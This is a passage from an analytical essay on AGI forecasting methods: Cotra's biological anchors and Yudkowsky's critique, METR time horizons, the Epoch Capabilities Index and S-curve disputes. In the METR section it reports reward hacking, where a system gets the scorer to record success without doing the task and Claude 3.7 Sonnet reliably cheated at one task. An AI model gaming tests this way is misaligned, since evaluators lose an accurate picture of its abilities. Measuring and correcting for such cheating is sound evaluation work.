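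He puts most of the blame on algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the observed figure was 3.0. Correcting this number alone raises growth from 3.6 to 8.3 times a year and cuts the 22 years to 13. Her main source was the OpenAI image-recognition study that Davidson also used, in which the computation needed halved every 16 months. She lengthened this halving time to two or three years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but could not yet do so for transformative AI. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Alexander says later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks like the image test, where people have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones.

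But even the unadjusted 16 months is too slow. It corresponds to a rate of 1.7 times a year, which would have cut the 22 years only to 18. So the choice of source contributed as much to the error as Cotra's adjustment did.

The expected rate of 3.6 may be too generous to her. Her doubling times give about 2.5 from 2025 on. At that rate, 12 orders of magnitude take 30 years, much closer to her median of 2050. Crox also used an expected rate of 2.5 for the model he was checking, and an observed rate of about 12.

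That model comes from Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). It includes the help that AI gives to AI research before AGI arrives, which brings the date forward. Alexander reports that with up-to-date growth figures it gives AGI in 2030. For Crox, however, faster growth alone moved the date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, he also cut the compute requirement from 10^36 FLOP to about 2 × 10^32, based on a rough guess that AI systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. The 2030 date therefore depends partly on a requirement that is still largely a matter of judgement.

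Alexander credits Cotra with expecting progress to come mainly from more computation when this was a minority view, and with coming close on both spending and prices. He also defends the anchors, arguing that the extreme ones cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the forecast. Still, he admits that the average may have come out sensible by luck. At the growth Cotra expected, the choice between a short and a long horizon moves the date by at least nine years, so it would be a mistake to be confident in the middle anchor on intuition alone.

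The retrospective also discusses a criticism from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for the price trend and algorithmic progress. The model's error in algorithmic progress supports his criticism. Alexander estimates that Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to AI arriving as early as the median forecaster now expects.

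A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out a difficulty with the diagnosis. When Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes, and none of them was simply faster algorithmic progress. This suggests there was more than one way to see that the forecast was too late, though it doesn't show that Alexander is wrong about the numbers.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks the method would have failed even with better numbers. He argues this in a 2021 essay written as invented conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others.

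The date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters have a graph of available computing power but none of the growth of knowledge, and they know almost nothing about how the computing power needed depends on knowledge. Ignorance about either of the last two is enough to ruin a forecast, even one based on careful study of the retina.

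Yudkowsky argues that biology can't fill the gap because brains and machines use resources differently. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, since everyone knows that chips and neurons use energy differently. They use computation differently too. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel, whereas a chip can do billions of steps one after another. Yudkowsky thinks the comparison seems more reasonable for computation than for energy only because people know less about computation.

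I don't think the comparison with energy fully works. According to Epoch AI, many of the methods behind deep learning had existed for decades but became competitive only when researchers had more computation, and performance improves fairly predictably as computation grows. Nothing similar is true of electricity as such. But this shows only that computation matters, not that the amount in a brain or in evolution is the right amount.

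Yudkowsky next assumes that the computation required falls over time, because people learn how to build AI and rarely forget. An estimate based on a wasteful process is therefore probably too high, and a forecaster shouldn't treat it as a median, which is as likely to be too low as too high. He says that in 2006 he dismissed the figure of 10^43 as absurdly large, though he didn't know that gradient descent (the standard way of training neural networks, by many small corrections) would be the more efficient method.

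Cotra's model does include falling computation requirements through its algorithmic trend. Yudkowsky replies that a new method is more than a faster version of the old one. If better algorithms had only been halving the computation required every two to three years, then someone in 2021 with the techniques of 2006 could have matched any modern system by using about 50 times as much computation. He doesn't believe this, because in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with many layers.

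Later evidence gives him some support. Epoch AI found that the most important innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that needed far less computation than its rivals, work best at large scale. The gain from an algorithm therefore depends on how much computation it runs on, and a single yearly multiplier is only an approximation. Gains also vary widely from one improvement to another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites work in which five well-known improvements to language models had a combined gain of less than 1.5 times, and gives a rough guess of 3 times for a single design change that activates only part of the network at a time.

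### Whether a bad estimate can still be a bound

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, had explained the method to general readers in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). In a reply to Yudkowsky that December, he argued that the anchors can still inform a forecast, or set bounds on it, even if they can't pick out a year.

Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, so Epoch AI treats the date at which it becomes affordable as a *soft upper bound* on the date of transformative AI. If somebody finds a cleverer way, AI arrives earlier. This fits surprisingly well with Yudkowsky's position. He is confident that people could in principle build a mind that uses less computation than a brain, which makes the brain's figure a ceiling on what the best design would need. But the arrival date depends on the first design that works, which could need more computation than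 a brain uses.

Moravec's forecast, read as an upper bound, implied that AGI would arrive by about 2010, which was wrong. Evidently a bound works only if its anchor includes everything the brute-force approach requires, and Moravec's anchor left out the computation needed for training.

As of 2026, judging by how other forecasts have moved, Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error in Cotra's forecast. Astral Codex Ten puts the current range of serious opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. But the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. Alexander sees only one break in the trends since 2020, in about 2024, when developers began to let models do much more computation while answering, and he doesn't count it as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. He thinks Yudkowsky's argument still holds because it allowed for either deep learning producing general AI quickly or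 people finding something better well before 2050.

The argument is reasonable but would be hard to prove wrong. Somebody could have used it in 1988 to say that AGI would come sooner than Moravec expected. Yudkowsky also gave no date in the essay, so nobody can score him as they can Cotra.

Events have barely tested the bounds. If effective compute has grown by a factor of 10.7 a year since GPT-3, it passed the median of the lifetime anchor in late 2024 and is now around 10^30 FLOP. AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so the lifetime figure was probably too low, as Cotra thought. But 10^30 is only a hundredth of the short-horizon median, so the other five anchors have not been tested. The claim that Cotra's estimate was 20 years too late rests on what forecasters now believe, and they could be wrong. AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in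 2023 gave a median of 2047, which is not far from Cotra's.

Some later forecasts keep Cotra's trends but drop the biological analogy. Epoch AI's model, for example, has the same components as hers but replaces the analogy with a second extrapolation. It bounds the required computation using scaling laws, the measured relation between a network's performance and the computation used to train it.

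### The evolutionary selection effect

The evolution anchor also depends on the inference that, because evolution produced general intelligence on Earth without foresight, engineers with as much computation and some foresight should be able to do it too. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom describe a problem with this inference in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Only intelligent beings can ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, so whoever asks will find that it evolved in their own history, even if it never evolves on nearly every other planet with life.

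Suppose that intelligence evolves either on one in ten planets with animals or on one in a billion, and that the universe is big enough to contain intelligent life in both cases. Either way, every observer finds that intelligence evolved on their own planet, so the fact that it evolved on Earth is not evidence for either rate. Similarly, somebody who interviews only lottery winners can't learn the odds of winning from the fact that they all won.

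Some philosophers reject this reasoning and think that a hypothesis gains support in proportion to the number of observers it implies. By that rule, our existence favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily by a hundred million to one. The question is unsettled, so human evolution could be either weak or very strong evidence, depending on which of these respectable views one accepts.

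Evidence from other branches of the tree of life avoids most of the problem. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a simple animal that lived more than 500 million years ago, and octopuses have since become good at solving problems. Humans would be here whether or not that had happened, so octopus intelligence is evidence that evolution can reach that level without extraordinary luck. It doesn't show how likely the step is from a clever animal to one that does mathematics, which as far as anyone knows has happened only once.

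The evolution anchor's estimate depends on how many planets' worth of evolution it counts. If intelligence arises on one planet in a million, rerunning evolution would take about a million attempts on average, raising the requirement from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. That adds 11 years if growth is 3.6 times a year and 6 years if it is 10.7 times, assuming growth could continue for that long. The direct effect on Cotra's forecast is small because she gave this anchor a weight of only 10%. But the rarity of intelligence could also indirectly affect her other anchors, which assume that engineers will find a design about as good as the brain's. If evolution needed a million planets to find one, engineers may also find it hard.

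### What computation alone may leave out

The evolution anchor includes only the computation done by nervous systems, but anyone rerunning evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the environment. A worm's nervous system takes a few thousand FLOP per second, while even a crude simulation of its surroundings might take a billion. With 10^21 worms over a billion years, the total would be about 3 × 10^46 FLOP, some 300,000 times Cotra's figure. Much simpler surroundings might be enough, but nobody knows how simple they could be.

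The lifetime anchor counts 32 years of learning but leaves out the large amount of structure that evolution has already built into a newborn's brain. Engineers would have to find something equivalent, either by design or by trial and error. If this took a hundred full-sized training runs, the compute requirement would rise a hundredfold, which means a delay of two to four years at the observed and expected rates. The delay would be much longer if trial and error on this scale could never find the structure. It may be compact, since human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, but it could still be hard to find.

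People also learn by moving around and handling things. Language models have gained many abilities without bodies, learning mostly from text, so a lot of cognitive work probably doesn't require bodily experience. If some of the remaining abilities do require it, computation may not be the limiting resource. In the medium-horizon example, 10^13 rounds of nine hours each come to ten billion years of experience, which a million robots running continuously would need 10,000 years to collect. Developers would have to simulate the experience or find a way to learn from much less. The formula behind the neural network anchors has no term for the resources needed to simulate a world.

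## Extending a measured trend to a threshold

Cotra estimated when computation would reach a certain amount, and needed an analogy with biology to choose that amount. A forecaster can avoid this analogy by measuring what AI systems can do and extending the trend. Since 2025 the most influential measure has been the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project considers METR's tasks the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

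### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on the tasks in its suite. Version 1.1, from January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and an automatic scorer checks whether each attempt succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that people typically make about four attempts at a task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable time and used an expert's estimate.

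METR then runs an AI system about six times on each task and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve gives the probability p that the system completes a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h, and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, from August 2025, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon is 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These two values make k about 0.8, so the curve gives GPT-5 about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

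The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often mistake it for how long a system can work by itself. When AI systems complete a task, they are usually several times faster than a person. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a system has even odds on each one. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

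Horizons have grown very quickly. GPT-4, from 2023, had a 50% horizon of about four minutes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, has an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. On 20 November, METR published new results from an enlarged suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

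The horizon's doubling time depends on the period measured. METR originally estimated seven months for 2019 to early 2025. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, but in March it corrected a modelling mistake that had affected its measurements. Estimates since then have mostly been around four months, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at four months per doubling this shifts a forecast by about five months. METR may also have used stronger people to time the harder tasks,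 which might change the doubling time itself, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias.

### From a horizon to a date

If the doubling time stays constant, the wait until the horizon reaches a threshold is

waiting time = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ present horizon).

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go. The formula requires a threshold, and *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) proposed one for the scenario *AI 2027*. Its target is a *superhuman coder*, a system that can do any coding task in AI research that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human research engineer. This target is narrower than AGI, since a superhuman coder may be unable to choose research directions or do other jobs.

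Lifland's median estimate of the 80% time horizon a superhuman coder needs was ten work-years, with an 80% interval from one work-month to 1,200 work-years. He thought a horizon of six months would be enough on real tasks, measured by how long the best people take, and he took ten years to be the equivalent on METR's tasks and timings.

Suppose the present horizon is 3.1 hours at 80% success and a work-month is 160 hours. To reach one work-month, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 52, or 5.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes about 23 months. Reaching ten work-years, at 2,000 hours a year, takes 12.7 doublings. The table shows the waits in months from May 2026.

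| Threshold at 80% success | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 17 | 23 | 40 |
| Ten work-years | 37 | 51 | 89 |
| 1,200 work-years | 57 | 78 | 137 |

In the middle column, Lifland's range of thresholds gives dates from April 2028 to November 2032. The highest threshold is 15,000 times the lowest, yet the dates are only 55 months apart, because the wait depends on the logarithm of the threshold. But the wait is proportional to the doubling time. In the middle row, doubling times that differ by a factor of only 2.4 spread the dates over 52 months, from June 2029 to October 2033. Forecasters therefore need a much more precise estimate of the doubling time than of the threshold.

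The threshold still matters. Jurkovic's median was only one and a half work-months, which shortens the wait on the same trend from 51 months to 25. The starting value hardly matters by comparison. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours instead of 3.1, which brings every date in the middle column forward by about six weeks.

Lifland and Jurkovic also made several adjustments that the table leaves out. They added about four months for making the system fast and cheap, subtracted about one month because companies may have better models than those they have released, and allowed for AI speeding up its own development. They combined the result with that of a second method, which starts from a research benchmark and adds time for each further gap.

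### Faster and slower curves

The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Lifland gave this a 45% chance. He gave another 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each takes 10% longer. The next table gives the waits in months if the first doubling takes four months.

| Threshold at 80% success | Each doubling 10% shorter | All equal | Each doubling 10% longer |
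|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 18 | 23 | 29 |
| Ten work-years | 29 | 51 | 94 |
| 1,200 work-years | 35 | 78 | 218 |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the choice of threshold has little effect on the forecast. Starting from four months, the doubling times 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … add up to 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within that time and passes every finite threshold before then. An infinite horizon would mean that the system can do tasks of any length at the stated success rate, which is less absurd than it sounds. Lifland and Jurkovic argue that going from one-month to two-month tasks may be a smaller step than going from one day to two, because a person who can plan for a month has most of the skills needed to plan for two. They admit that this may not carry over to AI, which has so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

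This assumption helps explain why their dates were so early. They started from a 15-minute horizon in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. If every doubling took the same time, the horizon would reach ten years in spring 2031, but Lifland's version of the model gave a median of 2027, which he moved to 2029 a month later. Most of the difference comes from the model's allowance that doublings may get shorter and from AI's help with AI research.

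It takes a long time to collect enough data to distinguish these curves. From the same inputs, the horizon reaches 3.1 hours in July 2026 if every doubling takes the same time, and in May 2026 if each doubling is shorter than the last. Claude Mythos Preview appeared on METR's chart in May, two months earlier than equal doublings would predict, but one model is very weak evidence for shortening doublings because its measured horizon could be far off. The faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027* was even steeper. A commenter under tdo's post pointed out in 2025 that the line reached four hours by the end of that year, and called GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against it. The line did turn out to be too early, though by months rather than years.

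The rate also depends on which success level the forecaster uses. People fail at long tasks too, so a fixed 80% success rate may be an unfair standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead measures the longest tasks at which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and the trend suggests human-level reliability in 2026 or 2027. But this forecast covers only tasks like METR's, which are much tidier than most work.

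### Cleaner tasks than real work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, so that people and AI systems start with the same information. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours, and someone who knows the project well might need much less time. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance was substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. Horizons in other fields show similar exponential trends, but METR expects the horizons themselves to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

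The November update adds more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), an account of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the evaluations and considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One plausible explanation is that companies train models by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer.

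AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents (AI systems that do programming tasks on their own) complete research tasks at the company. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

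People can read these figures very differently depending on the success rate they require. A rough calculation that fits METR's type of curve to the two success rates in each month puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so it barely grew. The agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 80% values are only a rough guide because they lie far outside the range of the data. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved.

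Naam, who adjusted OpenAI's figures for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, also gets a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success, and about nine minutes for similar data from Google. He estimates that horizons derived from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed constant, it would only delay each forecast date. For a factor of 33, the delay would be about 20 months (five doublings at four months each). Lifland had already allowed for a factor of 20 between METR's tasks and real ones, which covers most of that delay. But Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, the formula should not use the doubling time measured on METR's tasks.

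The period he used is short, and a horizon at 80% success is sensitive to occasional failures with ordinary causes, such as a vague request. But a superhuman coder has to do real work, so forecasters should give these figures a lot of weight as more months of data come in.

### Measuring near the top of the scale

A ten-year threshold lies far beyond anything METR has measured. The January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report for February that even this suite was nearly saturated. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a system completes almost every task, the position of the curve depends on a few failures. The larger suite had already reduced this uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, the upper bound fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

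The tasks METR added in November should raise the limit of what it can measure, but nobody can extend the method very far. Four attempts at a ten-year task would take 40 work-years of skilled labour and produce a single point on the chart. For long tasks, either METR has to rely on people's estimates of how long the work would take, or forecasters have to trust that the trend continues where nobody has measured it.

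Nguyen and Fithian found a reason for caution within the range METR has measured. They used the results of 26 systems to estimate how difficult each task is for AI, and compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty mostly rises steadily with the logarithm of the human time, but it hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. A system therefore needs much less improvement to go from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Longer tasks could contain another flat stretch or an unusually steep one. A steep stretch would slow the growth of the horizon even if AI kept improving at the same pace, just as hard rock further on would slow the crew in the tunnel example.

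Scores also depend on how METR counts cheating. In a *reward hack*, a system gets the scorer to record a success without doing the task as intended. METR looks for such runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score. Lifland and Jurkovic left one task out of their research benchmark partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it and METR had not found instructions that stopped the cheating.

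If reviewers decided that a fifth of GPT-5's successes on tasks of about 2 hours 17 minutes were hacks, its success rate on those tasks would fall from 50% to 40%. If the success curve kept its shape, the model's 50% horizon would fall to about 83 minutes, a loss of three months of progress at a four-month doubling time. The doubling time would not change if the share of hacks were constant across models, but if newer models cheated more, counting hacks as successes would make the trend look faster than it is.

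### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon covers only one family of tasks. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. It uses *item-response theory*, the statistical method behind many school exams, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high score even if it never took the easy ones. However, Nguyen and Fithian point out that the score has no meaning outside the index. If every score were doubled, or raised by 100, and the difficulties were adjusted to match, the index would fit the data equally well.

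Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have risen fairly steadily. Epoch AI has found growth of 14 points a year since late 2024, and scores on OpenAI's internal version have grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). But there is no agreed ECI score for AGI, so forecasters have no threshold to extend the trend to.

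One way to set a threshold on the ECI scale is to convert one from the time horizon. Naam reports that among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, close to METR's own trend. A horizon of ten work-years is then about 63 points above Claude Mythos Preview and would take four and a half years to reach. This is close to the 51 months in the first table, which is mildly reassuring about the rate but doesn't independently support the threshold, since that is still Lifland's guess converted to ECI points.

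Gregory Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, that we can't say AI is improving steadily because AI capability has no scale on which every extra point is the same amount of improvement, as there is for temperature in degrees Celsius. A small step on a benchmark can be a huge gain in ability, and a large step can be a small gain. If Lewis is right, a straight line on the ECI and an exponential on METR's chart are both partly due to the scale. A forecaster can still predict when a measure will reach a given value, but the shape of the curve is poor evidence about how AI itself is improving.

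There are also signs that progress is speeding up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, which investigated Anthropic's research in autumn 2026, was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI's help with research. If growth in the time horizon sped up by the same factor across the field, reaching ten work-years would take 27 months instead of 51.

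That condition may well not hold. Naam notes that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. In a study of several measures, Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically, and warned that other abilities may not have sped up in the same way.

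### The S-curve dispute

Exponential growth cannot continue forever. Kurzweil and Modis disagreed about whether technology in general is growing exponentially or is partway up an S-curve, also called a *sigmoid*. The same disagreement over METR's chart is easier to examine because people could soon check the competing curves' predictions.

The early part of a sigmoid reveals very little about its ceiling. When an exponential reaches E, a sigmoid with the same early growth and a ceiling of C reaches E / (1 + E/C). When the sigmoid is at a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential is 11% higher. The exponential is twice as high only once the sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling, and METR's estimate for a single model can easily be off by that much. METR doesn't fit sigmoids to its data, since small changes in the measurements would produce very different ceilings, and it sees no sign of a slowdown.

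Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the Wharton School disagreed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted a sigmoid to METR's values for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The *inflection point*, where growth starts to slow down, was 6 June 2025. A sigmoid has reached half its ceiling at that point. OpenAI's o3, the leading model in the dataset at that date, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, so a curve that passed close to it would level off at around three hours.

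Their sigmoid fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they chose the sigmoid to minimise this error, while METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon. Squared error gives nearly all the weight to the newest models, since missing the horizon by 20% is an error of 27 minutes for GPT-5 and less than one minute for GPT-4. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

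Their second model offers a causal explanation, treating a system's ability as the product of two parts that each follow their own sigmoid. One is the *base* model, which improves with more data and larger networks. The other is *reasoning*, the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering, which OpenAI began to train explicitly with o1 in 2024. They estimate that the base part passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026.

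Ge and colleagues prove that a product of such sigmoids keeps growing steeply while each new sigmoid takes over from the previous one, and flattens once the final one has passed its inflection point. An apparent exponential could therefore be a series of separate breakthroughs, each producing only limited growth. If so, METR's trend would continue only if researchers kept making new breakthroughs.

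Later models did not follow either curve. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from May 2026, Scott Alexander put the paper first in a list of mistaken sigmoids because the next model was far off its curve. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a work week is more than ten times the ceiling of about three hours. Growth was also faster than both the two-part model and METR's original exponential. The two-part model was supposed to match that exponential until about July 2026 and then level off, but even if GPT-5's horizon had kept doubling every seven months, the original rate, it would have reached only about nine hours by October 2026.

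Alexander also cites solar power forecasts, which kept wrongly predicting that growth was about to level off, and United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which kept wrongly predicting that the fall would slow. He accepts that every exponential ends, but argues that it need not end just when somebody happens to be analysing it. This is correct, but a list of famous mistakes can't show how often people call the end of a trend too early. Measuring that would also require counting the cases where people extended a trend and it stopped. Alexander mentions one trend that did stop, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stalled at about 3,500 km/h.

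He thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it. In his view, anyone who treats AI as a mystery should fall back on Lindy's rule and expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, he gets another seven years on average, with a 22% chance that the trend lasts less than two. On the same assumptions, it has a 62% chance of lasting the 51 months to a ten-year horizon.

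However, Alexander says a trend's age should be counted from its last change, and METR's trend sped up in about 2024. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at roughly threefold a year before then and tenfold a year since. Counted from 2024, the faster trend was about two and a half years old in May 2026, and its chance of lasting another 51 months drops to 37%. So the fallback rule can make the middle forecast likely or unlikely, depending on what counts as a change.

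The failure of the Wharton curve also does not refute its causal argument. If past growth came from a series of breakthroughs, the straight line on METR's chart records how often they arrived and gives no reason to expect another. A trend without a known cause is weak evidence about what will happen several years beyond the data, however well it has held so far. Alexander could accept most of this, since he also prefers explanations to curves, but he would ask the sceptic for a model of what will run out and when.

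*METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to companies moving computation into reinforcement learning, which could grow very quickly because it started as a small share of their spending. Once it makes up a sizeable share, it can grow only as fast as total spending, so the pace should fall back in 2026 or 2027. There was no sign of this slowdown in November 2026, when the reported doubling time was 3.6 months. If the horizon returned to tripling each year, it would double about every seven and a half months and reach the ten-year threshold in the mid-2030s instead of 2030.

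## Listing the missing capabilities, and how past lists have fared

A system could reach a ten-year time horizon on METR's tasks and still lack something those tasks don't require. To account for such gaps, many forecasters list the hurdles between present systems and AGI and estimate how long each will take, so the accuracy of their dates depends on how good their lists are.

Forecasters identify missing capabilities in several ways. Some start from human psychology and check which human abilities machines lack, although a machine may not need to work as people do. Others look for tasks at which current systems fail, but it can be hard to tell which missing capability explains a failure. A few derive the required capabilities from a theory of intelligence, which helps only if the theory is right.

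### How earlier items turned out

For much of the 20th century, chess was on the list of capabilities that machines lacked. The only good chess players were people, who also have general intelligence, so it seemed that a machine would need general intelligence to beat them. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching about 200 million positions a second, but it could not hold a conversation. Because it won without general intelligence, its win was not a sign that AGI was near.

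Before GPT-4, most people would probably have said that top marks in the American AP Biology exam required a lot of reasoning. GPT-4 got them using an enormous amount of knowledge and, apparently, fairly shallow reasoning.

Other items turned out to be unnecessary, like the rules that Frey and Osborne expected programmers to write for every contingency. Erdil describes a related mistake. Between 2012 and 2019, the most successful AI systems learned from labelled examples to make predictions, such as which object a photo shows. Some economists concluded that AI was essentially cheap prediction, but models that write and draw soon made this description look much too narrow. Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. People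 tend to picture future AI as an improved version of current AI, which distorts their view of both what is missing and what is coming.

Some obstacles become apparent only after systems have overcome earlier ones. Self-driving cars did well in a 2007 contest in simulated city traffic, and by 2023 driverless taxis had covered millions of miles. Their developers had always expected snow, potholes and faded lane markings, but apparently not that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on the bonnets, or that a car would enter a building site and stop in wet concrete. The developers could not have discovered these problems while their cars still had trouble staying in lane.

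Nobody has counted how often listed hurdles turn out in each of these ways. The best-known cases are well known because they surprised people, so we can't estimate a rate from them. Estimating how many hurdles are still unlisted is a separate problem.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, whose 1988 forecast relied on the retina, also observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He attributed this, known as *Moravec's paradox*, to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at both. Abstract reasoning is much newer, so people do it slowly and with effort, and they mistake the effort for a measure of how hard the problem is.

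Forecasters who list missing capabilities make two opposite errors. They include things that feel hard, such as chess or calculus, which machines master early. They also leave out things that people do without noticing, such as recognising that a patch of grey road is wet concrete, and these are obvious candidates for unknown obstacles.

Erdil uses the paradox to predict that AI will reach human level first on tasks where it has far more data than a person and where evolution has given people the smallest head start. He therefore expects scientific reasoning to be relatively easy to automate, although an influential 2023 study of jobs treated a need for scientific skills as a reason to expect a job to be harder to automate. Recent AI results in mathematics fit his view. OpenAI says in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model GPT-5.6 Sol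 has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for decades.

But the paradox suggests the order in which capabilities will arrive but not when, and it is easier to apply in hindsight. People talk without effort, so a forecaster might have expected conversation to come late, yet chatbots could converse fluently before robots could reliably fold laundry. A more careful reading gets this order right, because speech is recent by evolutionary standards, but that reading is easier to reach once the outcome is known.

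### ARC-AGI, a test of one missing ability at a time

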